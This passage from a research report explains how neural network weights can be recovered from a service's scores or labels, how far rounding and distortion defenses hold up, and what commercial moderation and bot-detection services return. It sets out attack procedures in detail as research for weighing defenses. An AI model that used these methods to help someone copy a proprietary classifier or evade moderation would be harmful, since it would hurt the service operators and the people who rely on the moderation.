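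Tang and colleagues designed their own defense so that each returned set of probabilities could have come from as many different true sets as possible, while limiting the total change to the probabilities. They report that it protects better against these adaptive attacks than earlier defenses, with less distortion. It never changes the top label, so an attacker can still use the labels.

Rounding makes an attack slightly harder, because the attacker has to send more queries to recover the hidden digits. DLD and the linear version of AAA can move a score much further than rounding to two decimals does, but an attacker who knows the formula and sees enough digits can undo them without any extra queries. Rounding is also far less harmful to a customer who needs to set a threshold, since it never changes a score by more than 0.005 and never scores a worse email below a better one.

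Few studies directly compare these defenses with simpler ones. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested rounded scores. Khaled and colleagues dismiss shortened scores as ineffective against the best extraction attacks, which fits the earlier results on logistic models. Their own method trains a compressed version of a network to be accurate while giving probabilities unlike those of the full-size network. But they consider only attackers who see and use all the probabilities, so their results can't show whether the method works better than returning only labels.

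*Model Privacy* (2025) is more theoretical and looks for the best defense both when the operator knows the attacker's method and when they don't. It compares the loss of usefulness with the protection gained for four kinds of learning algorithm, including neural networks. An operator rarely knows the method in advance, and a distortion tuned to defeat one attack may do little against another, as happened with AAA.

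## Neural network weights recovered from outputs and from labels

An operator who doesn't want to return distorted scores can return only labels. Training a copy on those labels gives an approximation of the original network. Cryptographers have tried to recover the weights themselves, almost to the last digit. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) write in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that four earlier papers on exact recovery described label-only output as a defense. They then recovered some very small networks from labels alone.

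### A network made of flat pieces

These attacks mostly target networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is active when its sum is positive. Take an invented spam filter with two inputs, x and y, and two neurons:

A = max(0, 2x + y − 10)

B = max(0, y)

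raw output = 0.5A + B − 6

The raw output is the logit of the confidence score, and the filter blocks an email when the raw output is above zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the raw output is a linear function of x and y. For positive y, it is y − 6 where A is inactive and x + 1.5y − 11 where A is active. A larger network has many more regions like these, but its output is still linear inside each one. The output is continuous across the edge of a region, but its slope changes abruptly there.

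*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) showed that these changes of slope can reveal the ratio of a neuron's weights. If the attacker holds y at 6 and raises x, the output stays at 0 until x = 2, then rises by 1 for each unit of x, so a neuron must switch at (2, 6). If the attacker holds x at 2 and raises y instead, the slope changes from 1 to 1.5 at the same point. The two changes, 1 and 0.5, are in the same 2:1 ratio as A's weights, because each is one of those weights multiplied by A's outgoing weight of 0.5.

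The attacker can't separate A's own weights from its outgoing weight, but doesn't need to, because doubling A's weights and constant while halving its outgoing weight leaves every output unchanged. The attacker does need the sign of A's weights and constant, which the changes of slope don't determine. A neuron active on the other side of the line, max(0, 10 − 2x − y), would cause the same changes. A layer of n neurons has 2^n possible combinations of signs.

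Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and repeat the procedure on the second layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov tested this on networks of several sizes. The numbers in a network's name give the length of its input, the number of neurons in each hidden layer and the number of outputs:

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in a parameter |
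| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 1 × 10^−11 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 1 × 10^−12 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 8 × 10^−10 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1 × 10^−9 |

The largest of these networks classified handwritten digits, and the attack took less than an hour. The attack used about 30 queries per parameter, compared with one for a logistic model, because the attacker has to search for the points where the slope changes.

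In many deeper networks, finding the signs still took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a way to find them in polynomial time and demonstrated it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The paper used the 2020 method for the rest of the recovery.

### What is still visible in the labels

If the invented filter returns only "allow" or "block", the attacker can find its decision boundary by bisection and follow it. To the left of x = 2, the boundary is the horizontal line y = 6. At (2, 6) it bends and then follows the line x + 1.5y = 11. The bend shows that a neuron switches there.

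With exact outputs, the attacker can detect neuron A anywhere along the line 2x + y = 10, but with labels, only where that line meets a decision boundary. One such point isn't enough to determine the ratio of A's weights. But suppose the filter has a third label, and another boundary bends at (4, 2). If A causes both bends, it must switch along the line through (2, 6) and (4, 2), which is 2x + y = 10.

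The attacker must also work out which bends belong to the same neuron. In two dimensions, any two points lie on a line, so the attacker would need a third bend to confirm a match. In a network with more inputs, each bend extends along a surface and gives more information, so two bends are less likely to match by accident, but matching them still became a major bottleneck.

### Four neurons, then almost a million parameters

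Chen, Dong and colleagues avoided the matching problem by guessing. They collected points on the decision boundary and measured its direction at each one. For a network with n neurons, they chose n + 1 of these points, guessed which neurons were active at each, and solved the resulting linear equations for the weights. After trying many guesses, they kept the network whose labels agreed best with the original's.

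Chen, Dong and colleagues estimate that the computing time grows in proportion to n × 2^(n² + n + k), where n is the number of neurons and k is the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, that is about 17 million steps for four neurons and about 5 × 10^34 for ten. Later papers describe the number of queries as polynomial, but the estimate by Chen, Dong and colleagues for deep networks includes a factor of 2^n. That factor is only 16 for four neurons, so computing time, rather than the number of queries, kept the experiments small.

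The label-only attacks recovered networks with up to about 100,000 parameters, similar to the 2020 result. These networks had at most four neurons, so nearly all of their parameters must have connected a very long input to those few neurons. The number of neurons is therefore a better guide to the difficulty of a label-only attack than the number of parameters.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that needs only polynomial time and a polynomial number of queries. They follow the decision boundary from bend to bend instead of guessing which neurons are active. To find a neuron's sign, they walk along the boundary in both directions from a bend that the neuron causes. The neuron usually affects later layers more strongly on its active side, so the next bend caused by a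 later layer tends to be closer on that side.

They report recovering all 935,370 parameters of a network that classifies small photographs. The network has 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons each, a fourth hidden layer of 64 neurons, and ten outputs. They estimate that the earlier label-only method would have needed 2^256 steps.

The experiment did not show that someone with only labels could do the same, because the weight recovery used information from inside the network, as Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. They also quote Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues acknowledging that the reported time left out the matching of bends, which would have taken "weeks of computation" if done naively. Chen, Tang and colleagues put the time for the first layer alone at about 826,000 hours, or 94 years. This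 is a rough extrapolation from a sample of 200 bends, but it makes the original demonstration look much less practical.

### Neurons that almost never switch off

The polynomial-time claim also depends on finding bends for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, objected that some neurons almost never switch. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes max(0, u + 3), where u is the output of a first-layer neuron. Since u can't be negative, the second-layer neuron is always active and never bends the boundary. The attacker has no bends from which to recover its weights, but the neuron still affects every later layer that uses its output.

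Ito and colleagues looked for such neurons in trained networks. The number of queries needed to make some neurons switch even once grew exponentially with network depth. The attack can ignore a neuron that is always inactive, because it contributes nothing to the output, but leaving out one that is always active causes errors that can stop the recovery of later layers.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had remarked that such neurons were rare, but Ito and colleagues object that even one can be enough to block the attack. The polynomial bound holds if neurons switch reasonably often, but their tests on trained networks show that this isn't a safe assumption for deep ones.

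They also proposed a workaround. In the example, if a third-layer neuron adds twice the always-active neuron's output to its sum, the contribution is 2u + 6. The attacker can recover this contribution from the third-layer neuron's bends without knowing the always-active neuron's own weights. The copy then gives the same answers as long as the neurons that seemed always active remain so. The attacker doesn't recover the exact weights, but this matters very little to an attacker who only wants the same answers.

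### What the 2026 attacks recovered

Chen, Tang and colleagues cut the time needed to match 2,000 bends from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. For each pair of bends, the earlier method compared about twice as many directions as the layer has inputs. One of the new methods compares only four directions. Another calculates an approximate direction for the neuron's weights from each bend and checks whether two such directions are nearly parallel.

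They then ran the attack using only labels on two types of trained network. One has 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs. The other, LeNet-5, is an older image classifier whose convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights across the whole image:

| Part recovered | Labels used | Hours | Largest error in a parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64-neuron network, first layer | 21 million | 0.05 | 5 × 10^−14 |
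| 64-neuron network, second layer | 1.8 billion | 4.2 | 4 × 10^−13 |
| 64-neuron network, 26 neurons of the third layer | 4.9 billion | 6.6 | 1 × 10^−11 |
| LeNet-5, both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 | 1 × 10^−11 |

These results don't include the signs for the 64-neuron network. On the 935,370-parameter network, the faster matching took hours instead of the estimated decades, and the attack recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second. But the researchers used the network's internal gradients to find the bends, so an attacker who sees only labels would need more than the 7 million queries they report.

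The two LeNet-5 layers contain only 2,550 weights, not counting the constants. An earlier attack that used exact outputs recovered the same layers with about 164 million queries, and the label-only attack needed roughly 13 times as many. The comparison is rough because the methods differ in other ways too, and the label-only attack recovered the weights more precisely. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the exact-output attack would cost about $82,000 and the label-only attack about $1 million.

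Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out every step of the extraction on trained networks using only labels. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Each copy gave the same label as the original for more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise, so the result doesn't show how often the copies would agree with the originals on real images.

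Their main improvement was to find the signs without extra queries, by comparing the direction of a neuron's weights with the direction of the boundary on either side of each bend. Across many bends, the angle between these directions varies more on the neuron's active side. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, 50 bends per neuron were enough to get 506 of 510 signs right in the last four hidden layers, excluding neurons that were always active or always inactive. The walking method combines results from 100 to 1,000 bends and needs new queries at each one.

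In these studies, the largest trained network by neuron count that an attacker recovered from start to finish using only labels has 96 hidden neurons. The 935,370-parameter network is far larger, but recovering it relied on information that an outside attacker wouldn't have.

### Conditions that a real service may not meet

Both the exact-output and label-only attacks generally assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how wide they are. They also assume ReLU neurons, high-precision arithmetic and the freedom to submit any real numbers as inputs. The last assumption fails for an image service that accepts only whole-number pixel values, because the attacker can't take tiny steps around a bend.

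*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that the attacks don't apply to the larger convolutional networks it studies, partly because those networks use 16-bit arithmetic and the attacks typically need 64-bit. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address the attacker's need to know the network's design.

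The attacks also recover the network layer by layer, so each step needs an accurate copy of the layers before it. A small error in an early layer can spoil the recovery of later ones.

### The same labels with different probabilities

Even a perfect label-only attack can't fully recover a network's logits. Ito and colleagues note that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same linear function of the input to all of them, never changes the network's labels. The multiplication does change the probabilities, but the addition doesn't, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

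As with the logistic filters, a copy with half the multiplier assigns the same labels but returns different probabilities. At x = 4 and y = 6, it gives a score of 0.73 instead of 0.88. Chen, Dong and colleagues still treat the two as equivalent, because they count an attack as successful if the copy's output is any fixed positive multiple of the original's.

If a copy is correct except for the scale of its output, the attacker can find that scale from a single exact score. For example, if the service returned 0.88 for the email at (4, 6), the attacker would know to double the copy's output. The attacker would need two scores if the operator used an unknown threshold instead of 0.5.

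An attacker can learn more about steepness from labels here than with a logistic filter. The raw output changes by 1 per unit of movement straight across the horizontal part of the invented boundary, and by about 1.8 after the bend. Once the attacker knows the line along which A switches, only one ratio between these slopes is possible, because the output cannot jump at that line. The attacker can therefore learn that confidence changes about 1.8 times as fast after the bend as before it, but not the actual rate in either place.

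### Rounding the raw output

In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that limiting the precision of outputs does not generally prevent extraction. They cite the label-only attacks and *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a spring 2026 course report by MIT students Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja.

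The 2020 attack measures tiny changes in the output, some as small as 10^−11. Noman and colleagues found that it recovered eight of nine small networks at full precision but none when they rounded the raw output to steps of about 5 × 10^−10. An honest user would not notice that rounding. When they instead rounded the weights to 16 bits, the attack was nearly as successful as at full precision, because the network's output still consisted of exact linear pieces.

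They then adapted the attack to use larger movements. If the output rises by 1 per unit and the service rounds it to steps of 0.01, a movement of 0.64 units crosses about 64 steps. Counting the steps gives the slope to within about 1.5%. The movement has to stay inside one linear region, so coarser rounding makes suitable places harder to find. The table shows how many of six networks with one hidden layer the adapted attack recovered:

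| Rounding step | Networks recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 0.0000000005 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.000002 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.000008 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.00003 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.0001 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.008 | 0 of 6 |

Noman and colleagues used a loose definition of success, counting any copy whose average error was less than half the average size of the original's output. With the finest rounding, the smallest errors were around 0.01%, which is close to real recovery. But on a wider network with 40 hidden neurons, the error was 12% even with that rounding.

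The safety of coarser steps is also uncertain. In a preliminary test on one network with two hidden layers, the adapted attack still produced a copy with an error of about 11% at a step of 0.008, which Noman and colleagues suggest is safe. Their method also doesn't search for the exact inputs at which the rounded output changes. Bisection can locate these inputs precisely, as in the one-dimensional filter, and two of them inside the same linear region would give an accurate slope. An attack that used them might therefore succeed with much coarser rounding.

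Rounding that leaves the labels unchanged can't protect a network better than label-only output does, because an attacker can ignore the rounded scores and use only the labels. But rounding may force the attacker to make far more queries, and label-only attacks have so far fully recovered only small networks.

Wu and colleagues' own experiment shows why a defense needs testing against an attacker who adapts to it. TraintoDefend trains neurons to have similar weights, which was supposed to make them switch at the same time and hide their separate effects. They rarely switched together within the attack's small steps. The original attack failed because it treated similar neurons as the same one. With a better matching rule, Wu and colleagues recovered the protected first layer's weights, up to sign and scale, in all six networks they tested. These attacks used exact outputs, and the widest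 layers had 64 neurons.

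## What moderation and bot-detection services return

Researchers controlled the classifiers in most of the experiments so far. Companies also offer classifiers that screen comments, images and web traffic. Some of these return one of four possible answers, while others return a number with about 16 digits. All six services compared here send the answer to the website or app that uses the service, not to the person who wrote the comment or visited the site.

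### Scores, bands and severity levels

OpenAI's free moderation service checks text and images for 13 kinds of harmful content and returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each. The example in OpenAI's *Moderation* is a frame from a war film, with a violence score of 0.8599265510337075. Rekognition, an image service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, returns a confidence from 0 to 100 for each type of unwanted content it finds. It leaves out anything below 50 unless the customer sets a different minimum, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*.

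According to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, Google's image checker rates each image in five categories, such as "adult" and "violence", using five verbal bands from "very unlikely" to "very likely". These ratings carry at most 11.6 bits of information per image. An older version of Google Cloud's code library also includes a numeric confidence score for adult content, but it is marked as obsolete.

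Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns a whole-number severity level, not a confidence score. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines levels from 0 to 7, which rate how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. A customer who blocks everything at level 4 or above is deciding how much harm to tolerate, not how sure the classifier has to be. Customers can also request a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which is the only one available for images.

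The two bot detectors give more detailed scores to some customers than to others. Google's reCAPTCHA scores each visit from 0.0, for a probable bot, to 1.0, for a probable person. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, the score has 11 levels, but a new customer gets only 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. To get the other levels, a customer must add a billing account, which triggers an automatic security review. With only four levels, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same effect. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, reserves its scores from 1 to 99 for enterprise customers who buy its bot-management product. Other customers see only groups such as "likely automated", which covers scores from 2 to 29. Commercial reasons could explain both restrictions, although Google's security review suggests that it also wants to check who gets the detailed scores.

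| Service | Answer | Possible values | Who receives it | Who sets the threshold | Stated purpose of the format | Documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reCAPTCHA | Score | 11, or 4 without a billing account | Site's server | Site; suggested default 0.5 | More detail than earlier versions | Google Cloud, undated, as of October 2026 |
| SafeSearch | Band for each of 5 categories | 5 | Developer | Developer | Stable results when the model changes | Google Cloud, undated, as of September 2026 |
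| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity for each of 4 categories | 8 or 4 | Developer | Developer | Shows how serious the harm would be | Microsoft, November 2025 |
| Rekognition | Confidence for each label | Decimal number from 0 to 100 | Developer | Developer; default minimum 50 | None given | AWS, undated, as of August 2026 |
| OpenAI moderation | Flag and score for each of 13 categories | 2 for a flag; about 16 digits for a score | Developer | OpenAI for flags, developer for scores | Logging, routing, audits and human review | OpenAI, undated, as of August 2026 |
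| Cloudflare bot score | Score, or a group on cheaper plans | 99 | Site operator | Site operator | Separate rules for different parts of a site | Cloudflare, undated |

All the stated purposes concern usefulness to customers, not protection against attackers. Google uses bands in SafeSearch to give customers "highly stable results across model upgrades", according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision V1 API*. OpenAI's scores can also change after an upgrade, but it still returns the numbers and warns customers that they may have to recalibrate their thresholds.

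Bands don't automatically solve this problem. Suppose a new model lowers every score by 0.03, and a customer blocks images that score 0.8 or higher. An image that used to score 0.81 now scores 0.78 and gets through, whether the customer sees the number or a band that starts at 0.8. The provider would have to move the edge of the band to 0.77 to keep the decision the same. The company HUMAN Protocol ran a small test in 2025 and again in 2026. SafeSearch flagged a violent image the first time but not the second, though one image isn't enough to show how often this happens.

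### What an operator loses with less detail

Suppose a forum gets 10,000 comments a day, and its moderators can read 150 of them. The classifier gives 9,000 comments a score below 0.25, 500 a score between 0.25 and 0.5, 300 between 0.5 and 0.75, and 200 above 0.75. The scores are evenly spread within each range and well calibrated, so 80% of the comments that score 0.8 break the rules. The forum automatically hides the comments with the highest scores, but wants at most 5% of the hidden comments to be harmless. Moderators then read the rest, from the highest score down.

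With exact scores, the forum sets its threshold at 0.9 and hides 80 comments, of which about 76 break the rules. The moderators work down to a score of 0.725 and find another 121. The next table compares this with less detailed answers. The four bands have edges at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the label changes at 0.5:

| What the forum's server receives | Comments hidden automatically | Rule-breaking comments caught, including by moderators |
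| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact score | 80 | 197 |
| Two decimals | 76 | 194 |
| Four bands | 0 | 131 |
| Label | 0 | 109 |

Because the service rounds its scores, a returned score of 0.90 can mean a true score of only 0.895. A cutoff that low would push the share of harmless comments just over 5%, so the forum has to use 0.91 instead, which three fewer comments reach.

With four bands, the forum can't hide anything automatically, because 12.5% of the comments in the top band are harmless. The moderators read 150 of the 200 comments in that band, in no useful order. With labels, they choose from 500 flagged comments, 27.5% of which are harmless.

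Bands would work much better if the forum could choose the edges. Three bands, with edges at 0.725 and 0.9, would catch the same 197 comments as exact scores. But the forum needs scores to find those edges, and it would have to move them if it hired another moderator or the number of comments changed.

Two decimals are not enough for rare but serious content. If the forum wanted a person to read every comment scoring at least 0.004 for threats of violence, many of those comments would show up as 0.00. OpenAI's film frame scores about 0.002 for threatening harassment and 0.0000002 for sexual content, both of which would round to 0.00.

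### Private scores and visible actions

The forum's writers don't need to see any of these scores, and reCAPTCHA keeps its scores on the operator's side. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* explains that the visitor's browser receives a token and passes it to the site, whose server sends it to Google and gets the score back. The score never passes through the browser, whereas Proofpoint's headers could carry scores back to the sender in bounce messages.

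But writers can still see whether a comment appears at once, waits for a moderator or disappears, so they in effect learn which of three bands its score falls in. If the moderators always start with the highest scores, the waiting time also reveals something about the score. The writers don't know the scores at which the treatment changes, so the outcomes show roughly where the boundaries lie but not how steep they are. The moderators' judgments also make the outcomes a less reliable guide to the score. The forum could hide the waiting times by announcing all decisions together once a day, but honest writers would then have to wait longer.

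Keeping the score private also protects a forum less if it uses a public classifier, because other customers can get scores from the same model. The forum can then keep only its thresholds and any additional checks private.

Google advises sites to act behind the scenes instead of blocking visitors, for example by limiting unanswered friend requests from abusive users and sending risky comments to moderation. The only reason Google gives is that this protects the site better, but it probably also helps that visitors who don't notice an action learn almost nothing from it about the site's threshold. Google also suggests asking for a second proof of identity when the score is low. Visitors see that request, so it does reveal something about the threshold.

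Restricting people without telling them makes mistakes harder to correct, because they can't object to a restriction they don't know about. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* advises customers to tell users how they moderate content and why they might flag or remove it. A site can't fully follow both companies' advice for the same action, but it can tell a writer that it removed a comment as harassment without giving the score. Secrecy is easier to defend in bot detection than in moderation, because most visitors restricted by bot detection are not people, while nearly all users restricted by moderation are.

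### Checking the classifier

The forum's calculation assumed that its scores were well calibrated, but scores between 0 and 1 aren't necessarily calibrated. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a forum post, reproduces what appears to be older OpenAI documentation, which warned customers not to interpret the scores as probabilities. An operator can check calibration by asking people to judge, say, 200 comments that scored about 0.8. If only 100 break the rules, the scores overstate the probability of a violation. AWS also suggests comparing Rekognition's answers with human judgments at several minimum confidence levels.

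Outside researchers also need scores to check some of the companies' own claims. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision–recall curve for each category. Precision is the share of flagged items that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The area summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. In evaluations from September 2024 on samples from public data, OpenAI's results ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Because the service returns scores, outside researchers can run the same kind of test on newer data. If it returned only labels, they could calculate just one point on each curve.

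Scores can also reveal bias before it changes any decision. OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation models may treat sentences differently depending on which demographic group they mention. Suppose an auditor submits the same mild criticism of two groups, and the scores are 0.12 and 0.41. At a threshold of 0.5, both sentences get the same label, so only the scores show the difference. Spammers can compare scores in the same way to evade detection, so an operator who gives outsiders access to scores helps spammers as well as auditors.

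Microsoft recommends checking whether errors affect some groups more than others, and suggests starting with 50 texts or images per category. With a sample that small, a classifier that gets 10% of the items wrong could easily have a true error rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

Audits also have to include comments with low scores. The forum's moderators never look at the 9,000 comments below 0.25. If 1% of those break the rules, the forum misses 90 a day. *AWS's Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition* describes sending a random percentage of all results to human reviewers to audit the model, in addition to the uncertain ones. This feature is part of Amazon A2I, which AWS closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to *AWS's Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Rekognition*.

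### Giving outsiders limited access

Microsoft also recommends human review for people who think a service has wrongly flagged their content. The reviewer can look at the score, but the reason is usually more useful to the person appealing. A score of 0.91 doesn't show a writer which sentence caused the problem, though it could help them argue that the case was borderline if they knew the threshold was 0.9. A site could disclose the score only when replying to an appeal, which would slow down anyone trying to collect hundreds of scores.

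None of Microsoft's recommendations requires the operator to share scores with outsiders, and an outside auditor may not need unlimited queries. The operator could give the auditor a file of past comments with their scores and the final decisions. This file would also need protection, because if the classifier is logistic and the scores are exact, a few more comments than the model has features would normally be enough to copy the classifier. Rounding the scores to two decimals would make a copy less accurate and still allow most calibration checks.

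A bias test needs matched sentences, which a file of past comments won't contain. The auditor could instead write test sentences in advance and have the operator run them all at once. This would give the auditor the comparisons, but they couldn't use bisection to recover the rounded digits, because bisection requires seeing each answer before choosing the next query. Operators can also restrict who may send queries. For example, OpenAI lets only approved organisations use its separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse.
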